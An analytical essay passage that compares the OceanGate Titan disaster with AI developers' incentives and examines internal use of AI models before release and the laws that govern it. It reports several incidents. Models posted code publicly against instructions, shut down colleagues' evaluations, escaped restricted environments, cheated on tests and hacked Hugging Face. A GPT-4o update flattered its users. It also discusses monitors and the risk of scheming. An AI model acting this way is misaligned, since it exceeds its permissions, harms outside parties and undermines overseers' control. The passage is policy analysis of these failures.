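The NTSB blamed OceanGate's inadequate engineering, which left the company unaware of the hull's real strength. It concluded that damage from dive 80, made worse by later damage of unknown origin, caused part of the hull to buckle. The Coast Guard was less sure where the failure began, and thought it could have started at the glued joint at the front. It put more weight on Rush himself and on a workplace where people feared losing their jobs for raising concerns. Both investigations also blamed weak regulation. If Rush had lived, the Coast Guard's board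 would have recommended referring him to prosecutors for a possible manslaughter case.

### Why the risk of death did not make Rush careful

A threat to someone's life makes him careful only if he believes it is real. Suppose Rush valued his life at $100 million and thought that a thorough inspection after dive 80 would spare him a one-in-100,000 chance of dying. The inspection would have been worth $1,000 to him, less than the price of the cover. If he had put the chance at one in 50, it would have been worth $2 million, more than the $1.85 million he advanced to OceanGate in its last year.

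Rush's willingness to dive is strong evidence that he thought the *Titan* was safe. That he hid the crack in the first hull suggests some doubt, but he may have done so because he expected customers to overreact. Each return to the surface could also have increased his confidence. Even if every trip to the wreck had carried a 5 percent chance of disaster, the *Titan* would have had about an even chance of completing 13 of them. And because each dive can weaken a carbon fibre hull, the next dive may be more dangerous after a long run of successes.

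Rush also relied on the sensors to warn him in time to surface. An engineer from the University of Washington told the Coast Guard that the sensors could help a crew decide whether to dive, but could not predict a sudden collapse during a dive. Rush's trust in them gave him less reason to have the hull inspected.

Taleb and Sandis expect danger to remove careless people, but at OceanGate many of the cautious ones left first. The engineering director who worked on the first hull refused to dive in it because he did not trust the operating crew. Chris Brown, a British millionaire, withdrew from a planned trip, according to Fortune (2024). Rush's co-founder, Guillermo Söhnlein, turned down many chances to dive, though Fortune (2024) reports that this was partly to leave room for customers. Together with the firings, this left Rush with fewer colleagues who would tell him to stop.

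He was also afraid of losing the company, a danger much easier to see. At the 2018 meeting he told Lochridge that he could find "50 reasons why we have to call it off" and let the business fail. By 2023 OceanGate had spent its customers' fees and was asking staff to wait for their pay. Lochridge testified that the company cut costs because it wanted to reach the *Titanic* quickly and start making a profit, according to ABC7 Chicago's *OceanGate whistleblower says he had 'no confidence' in development of Titan sub*. In AP's *‘All good here’ Was One Of The Final Texts*, Tony Nissen, the first engineering director, agrees "100%" that there was pressure to get the *Titan* into the water, but doesn't say that it compromised safety.

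Rush's presence probably reassured his passengers, who could not judge the hull for themselves. A cameraman who joined a failed test dive found him "very convincing" and someone you "want to trust", according to PetaPixel's *Photographer Onboard Titan Sub Was Alarmed by OceanGate CEO's 'Cavalier' Attitude* (2023). Some earlier passengers told Fortune (2023) they had felt "in good hands". But his willingness to dive was no better proof of safety than the polio researchers' willingness to take their own vaccines. He also exaggerated the hull's safety margin and the number of test dives it had made.

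### Do people take more care when their own lives are at stake?

The *Titan* is a vivid but unrepresentative case, because there are no hearings when a designer who worries about dying checks the hull again and comes home. The film director James Cameron, who warned against carbon fibre hulls, piloted a specially designed submersible alone to the deepest part of the ocean in 2012 and returned safely. Rush's exposure to the danger may also have prevented something worse. OceanGate lowered the first hull to 4,000 metres empty before he took it that deep, and he made the first deep dive alone, when a chief executive who stayed on the ship might have sent an employee.

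Pilots of other commercial submersibles also share their passengers' danger, and the industry had a strong safety record before 2023. Unlike most of its rivals, the *Titan* had no outside certification. This suggests that a pilot's fear of death is not enough to keep a vessel safe unless someone else checks it, though it doesn't show how much the fear contributes.

Home-built aircraft offer a larger comparison, and Rush had built and flown one himself. In *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012), the NTSB reported that such planes made up nearly 10 percent of America's private and other non-airline aircraft but had 21 percent of that group's fatal accidents in 2011. Many of their pilots were risking their lives on planes they had built themselves. However, more than half of that year's accidents in home-built planes involved owners who had bought them used. Builders may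 therefore be safer than buyers, but if so, it could be because they know the plane better, not because they built it more carefully.

American rules let people take this risk themselves but limit how much they can impose it on others. The builder of an experimental plane must normally fly it for at least 25 hours before taking passengers, and can never charge them. The Coast Guard notes that commercial maritime rules have no "experimental" category, although OceanGate used that word in its passengers' liability waivers.

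Airlines are far safer than private flying, even though pilots in both face the same personal danger in a crash. American private and other non-airline flying has about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours flown. American passenger airlines did not lose a passenger in an accident between February 2009 and April 2018. Better aircraft, two trained pilots and strict maintenance explain most of the gap.

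Parachuting is the most popular example of skin in the game, because military riggers must be ready to jump with parachutes they have packed. That may well make them careful, but there seems to be no good comparison with riggers who never jump. American civilian rules rely on the jumper's own exposure to risk for the main parachute, which the jumper may pack without a licence, but only a certified rigger may pack the reserve, which is needed if the main parachute fails.

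### What AI leaders say about the danger

Rush told people that the *Titan* was safe, while several heads of AI companies say that their technology might be disastrous. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, and Elon Musk put the chance of annihilation at 20 percent. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says the risk is not zero but declines to give a figure. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

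These estimates are high, though they do not all measure the same thing, since people could survive some of the outcomes Amodei has in mind. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among forecasters with excellent records was 0.38 percent.

The leaders give two main reasons for continuing. One is the benefits, and Amodei argued in a 2024 essay that AI could compress a century of medical progress into five to ten years. The other is that somebody will build it anyway. In a 2015 email to Musk that later became public in court, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. Anthropic similarly argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus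 on safety should be among the leaders. Musk gave a more personal reason in 2025, saying that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it.

Sceptics suspect that AI leaders' warnings are partly advertising, because a technology that could end the world sounds valuable. If so, the leaders are less afraid than they claim, and the shared danger restrains them less.

### Why sharing the danger may not be enough

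Even a developer who fully believes the warnings risks only his own life. If releasing a model early raises the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, he accepts an added one-in-1,000 chance of dying, about a tenth of the risk that climbers take on Everest. With more than 8 billion people alive, the same decision causes more than 8 million deaths on average. A judgment-proof company similarly ignores whatever harm it cannot pay for. The developer may also care about his family and about strangers, but then his concern for them is restraining him, and not just the risk to himself.

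He may also gain a great deal personally. A billionaire has little use for more money, but he may want to be the person who built the most important invention in history. If he expects AI to cure the diseases that would otherwise kill him, he might even think the gamble is good for his own health.

When developers compete, fear of death can be a reason to hurry. Imagine a chief executive who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if his company builds superhuman AI first after careful testing, 12 percent if it builds it first in a rush, and 20 percent if a rival builds it first. If he would lose the lead by testing, rushing lowers his own chance of dying from 20 percent to 12. His rivals can make the same calculation about him. Making him more afraid of the catastrophe would then make him rush more.

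The industry's history fits this pattern. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI partly because they didn't trust Google with AI. Amodei and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic, partly over safety concerns, and Musk later started xAI as another alternative. Each company gave its founders more influence over how AI develops, but also added a competitor for everyone else to worry about.

The belief that someone else would do it anyway is hard to test, because everyone who acts on it helps to make it true. It is also a better excuse for being in the industry than for taking a particular shortcut, because the existence of a rival does not explain why a company skipped a two-day test.

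Developers also differ in how dangerous they think a given system is, and the most optimistic one may decide for everybody. If five companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will release it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It does not require anyone to be unusually reckless, although people who think a disaster is almost certain are presumably less likely to start an AI company.

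The leaders' high estimates of the risk suggest that they do not share Rush's belief that the whole venture is safe. They may be overconfident about something narrower. For example, each may believe that their own company would handle the danger better than its rivals, and they cannot all be right.

### When a further penalty can still matter

A court cannot fine or imprison anyone after human extinction, so a penalty for causing it adds nothing to a developer's fear of dying. But many disasters would leave plenty of people alive, including the executives responsible, some of whom might be better protected than the public. In 2016 Altman told the *New Yorker* that he had stored gold, antibiotics and gas masks and had land in California to escape to. He has since acknowledged that none of this would help if advanced AI went wrong. It might still protect him in a pandemic that criminals started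 with an AI model's help.

Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of a survivable disaster by *s* and the chance of extinction by *e*. The precaution is worth *sF + eL* to an executive who values his life at *L* and would pay a penalty *F* after a survivable disaster. If it cuts the first risk by one percentage point and the second by a hundredth of a percentage point, avoiding a $50 million penalty accounts for $500,000 of that value. Protecting his own life, which he values at $100 million, adds only $10,000. The penalty would then also reduce the risk of extinction, because the same precaution guards against both.

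This fails for precautions that only help against extinction. For example, a company might need an expensive test to find out whether a model would behave well only until it was too powerful to stop. If smaller failures would not reveal the same fault, *s* is zero, and no penalty for a survivable disaster would give the executive a reason to run the test. A law could still require the test and punish him for skipping it, while courts still existed to enforce it.

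For Rush, too, the useful time for a penalty was before the last dive. The threat of a manslaughter charge could hardly deter someone who was already risking death, and the charge could be brought only after people had died. A regulator with the power to ground the *Titan* after dive 80 could have threatened his business, and he took the risk of losing it seriously. The Coast Guard thinks that if the government had acted on Lochridge's complaint in 2018, OceanGate might have followed the rules or abandoned its plans for the *Titanic*.

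## AI companies using their own models before release

An engineer who tries her company's new AI model at work usually risks little more than some wasted time, whereas Stockton Rush risked his life whenever he dived in his own submersible. The case for making AI developers use their own models before release therefore depends mostly on what they would learn and whether anyone would act on it.

### What developers already do

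Frontier developers use their new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them publicly, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic gave its staff Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, on 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes what happened during those six weeks.

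Anthropic had previously let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour check in which a small team ran about a dozen sets of tests. These included replaying a week of real coding requests from staff and trying to get the model to steal secret keys. The team found no sign of hidden goals, and Anthropic let staff start using the model.

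The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that, in monitored internal use, where Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents. In one, the model was preparing code for an employee and posted it on a public website, which the employee had not wanted. In another, a researcher asked it to end one evaluation, and it shut down similar evaluations that colleagues were running, despite warnings to be careful.

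Monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses, so a small team could easily miss them in a day. Anthropic also had difficulty imitating very long working sessions in its automated tests. The company adjusted the model's training several times in response to the incidents, nearly all of which involved versions before the final one.

This is good evidence that internal use can reveal faults that tests miss. The internal use also exposed staff personally to a little of the risk, because the model published their code and interrupted their experiments.

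Companies have commercial reasons to encourage internal use as well. Sherwood News' *Big Tech’s strategy for selling AI* reports that Meta pushes its staff to use internal AI tools to the point that usage affects their performance reviews, and that technology companies point to their own use as proof that the products work. Employees whose reviews depend on using a tool have little reason to complain about it.

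### What a compulsory rule would have to settle

Companies now decide for themselves which staff use a new model before release, for what work and for how long. A law requiring such use would have to specify all of this, and say who could stop the release if the model behaved badly. Otherwise a company could comply by having a few employees use the model for trivial tasks.

Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal of this kind for AI. Taleb and Sandis supply the general principle but not the details. The main laws and recommendations on internal use are mostly meant to supervise or restrict it, out of concern about what a powerful model might do inside the company.

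Frequent updates would make a required period of internal use difficult to apply. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year, and six weeks of internal use for each would have taken 30 weeks. If the period did not restart when the developer changed the model, staff might spend most of it using a version that the public would never see. But restarting it after every change would give a developer that found a fault in week five a reason not to fix it. A sensible rule would restart the period only for large changes and always let a company go back to an older version immediately.

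### The update that flattered its users

One of those five updates shows that internal use achieves little when nobody has to act on the results. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the release happened.

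OpenAI trains a model this way by having it write answers, scoring them, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

Suppose an honest answer scores 7 out of 10 for quality and 5 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If only quality counts, the honest answer wins. If popularity makes up 30 percent of the score, the flattering answer wins by 6.9 to 6.4. OpenAI did not publish how much weight it gave each factor, but it believes something similar happened. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they seem to have weakened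 the main signal that had limited flattery.

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company then gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause the problem, so it was poorly suited to detecting it. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy.

Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, as they did before every launch. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few experts' impressions justified holding back an update that users liked. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

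The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The testers had noticed something but could not stop the release. At the time, the tests that could block a launch mostly checked for misuse by malicious users. OpenAI also measured problems such as deception, but mainly to track progress. A law requiring internal use would have changed little, because OpenAI's staff were already using the model.

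If staff notice 30 percent of a model's serious faults and managers act on one warning in ten, the company stops 3 percent of the faults before release. A law that doubled the share staff noticed would raise that to 6 percent. If managers instead acted on half the warnings, the company would stop 15 percent without staff using the model more.

OpenAI has since promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is staff's impressions and users like the model. Giving every tester a veto would probably block many good updates too. Instead, a warning could briefly delay the launch while somebody designed a test for the suspected fault. In April 2025, spending a few days measuring flattery would have been a minor inconvenience for OpenAI.

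### Why staff are poor stand-ins for the public

Even staff with the power to stop a release would miss many of the harms that have led to lawsuits. Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, for example, were teenagers, and AI companies do not employ children. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports claims on behalf of adults as well as teenagers. The claims allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

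Employees of an AI company differ from many of the people who use its products. They know that a chatbot can sound confident and be wrong, and many of them use it mainly for code. Too much praise for her code might irritate an engineer but would be unlikely to hurt her. Someone who is lonely or losing touch with reality may talk to the chatbot for hours every night and believe what it tells him. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that it had not focused enough on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

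AI companies also have far fewer employees than users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. If the model seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, it would harm 5,000 people. A company that tried the model on 5,000 employees would probably see no cases, even if its employees were typical users.

Employees are also unlikely to use the model to commit crimes. Anthropic's staff found Mythos Preview very valuable, but the company decided against a general release because tests showed it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Six more weeks of helpful work inside the company would not have reduced the risk of criminals misusing it after release.

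A developer can partly fill these gaps by paying a wider range of adults to try the model and asking psychiatrists to imitate vulnerable users. OpenAI said it might also let some users volunteer to try certain updates early. Volunteers would be more varied than staff, though people who sign up to test software are probably not the ones most at risk from it.

### How internal use can endanger outsiders

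An AI agent can act on other people's computers while an employee is trying it out before release, so the trial can harm people other than the employee.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined this danger early. Its paper *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) points out that the internal version of a model may have fewer safeguards than the public one and more access to the company's systems. Staff may also use it for especially sensitive work, such as building the next model.

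Using a model inside the company before release could create two dangers. The model might be secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and staff who let it do AI research could unknowingly help it gain resources or shape later models. Or the model might work as intended and speed up the company's research so much that a few people gained enormous power before anyone outside knew. The second danger could get worse if a law kept every new model inside the company for longer.

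The recommendations would make it harder to start using a model internally. Companies would test a model for scheming before staff could use it, give access only to people who needed it, and set up a board to oversee its use. They would also share safety information with government agencies and prepare emergency plans with them.

The first of these dangers now looks less remote. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI asked it to take on a public challenge, improving the training of a small language model, and to post the results only on the company's internal chat. The challenge's instructions were to post them publicly. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then posted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other competitors had already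 seen the method and used it.

After several such incidents, OpenAI stopped staff from using the model. Because each step can seem harmless alone, it built a monitor that looks at a whole series of actions and can pause the work until a person checks it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the day before it announced a much more serious escape.

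### The break-in at Hugging Face

That July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The tests were supposed to run in an isolated environment, but the agents got out, shared what they had learned with one another, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents were mainly looking for ways to cheat on the tests. Many of the tasks may have been impossible, and they rarely gave up.

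These were evaluations, which differ from everyday use in what people ask of the model and what safeguards they use. An evaluator may ask a model to do something dangerous, with some safeguards switched off, to find out what it is capable of. An employee using the model for everyday work has no reason to switch the safeguards off.

OpenAI was monitoring most of its staff's use of coding agents at the time, but not these evaluations. It later estimated that monitoring them with the same system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that giving a model the instructions and software it normally runs with in ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely.

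The break-in is therefore weak evidence against letting staff use a model for ordinary work. Most of the known escapes seem to have happened in testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the more than 80 losses of control California alleges against OpenAI also happened in tests. Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems in tests before release, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026). But a sensible developer will test a model before giving it to staff, so a compulsory rule would not protect outsiders from the risks of testing.

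As with GPT-4o, someone at OpenAI noticed a problem early. In late May, a team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how serious this was, and the evaluations resumed.

Fifteen state attorneys general complained in August that OpenAI had identified its own agents as responsible for the intrusion only after Hugging Face detected it and told the FBI. In their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they asked OpenAI to stop such evaluations until it could show they were under control, and to protect any staff who reported wrongdoing.

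OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, the first time it had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause was partly a response to the hacking abilities of a model called Astra. The company's new rules make clearer who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After one of the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

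When California sued OpenAI in November, a spokesman replied that the state was singling out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If he is right, that is a good argument for rules that apply to all the major labs.

### What the law requires of internal use

California passed such a law, SB 53, in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the law covers internal use because a model can be dangerous even if only employees use it.

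California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must explain how the company reviews those risks before releasing a model or using it "extensively internally", and how it deals with a model that might evade oversight. The company must also send a state agency a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to public announcement in half that time, so a summary of the risks during that period could easily arrive after the announcement.

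The law also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but losing control of a model counts only if somebody is hurt or killed, or if the harm reaches the law's threshold for a catastrophe, such as $1 billion of damage. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, provided the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in an evaluation designed to provoke it. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify, because the evaluation was designed to provoke hacking, which is not quite the same as deceiving OpenAI.

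A more basic objection is that the law sets no minimum standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a company could comply by announcing that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The group preferred New York's RAISE Act, which then required reasonable safeguards and barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

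New York has since rewritten the act. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as its effective date. The new text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's wording on internal use but is stricter about timing. Companies must report a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and need the regulator's agreement to send risk summaries on a different schedule.

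The European Union has a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to meet their duties under its AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the code requires a full risk assessment before major decisions such as releasing a model in Europe. Maheshwari and colleagues read the code and the two American laws as all requiring plans and risk reports covering companies' internal use of their models. They propose a single report that would satisfy all three, and a new one whenever a company gives its staff a substantially more capable or riskier model. That would suit fast releases much better than a quarterly summary.

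### When compulsory use would be worth the risk

A law requiring companies to use their own models before release should never force them to give staff a model that has failed a safety check. It could require a check before internal use and a period of internal use before release, so that a model too dangerous for employees could not be sold either. The check will miss some problems, as Anthropic's did, so a small group should use the model before the rest of the staff.

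The company would also need to monitor what the model does and be able to interrupt it, in evaluations as well as everyday work. An agent that is only fixing a spreadsheet does not need passwords to other systems or permission to post online. If the model were completely isolated, though, staff would learn little about how it behaves in ordinary work, which often involves the internet.

The people who approve the release should have to use the model for their own work. They would bear some of the risk personally if it could delete their files or send embarrassing emails in their names, and they would find it harder to dismiss complaints about problems they had seen themselves. They should also have to answer staff warnings in writing before the release. Someone whose pay does not depend on the launch date should be able to delay the release while the company investigates.

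A regulator could check most of this from records of the tests, the warnings and the replies. It would be harder to tell whether the executives had used the model seriously. The company's logs would show how many hours each executive's account had been in use, but an assistant could have been using it on the executive's behalf.
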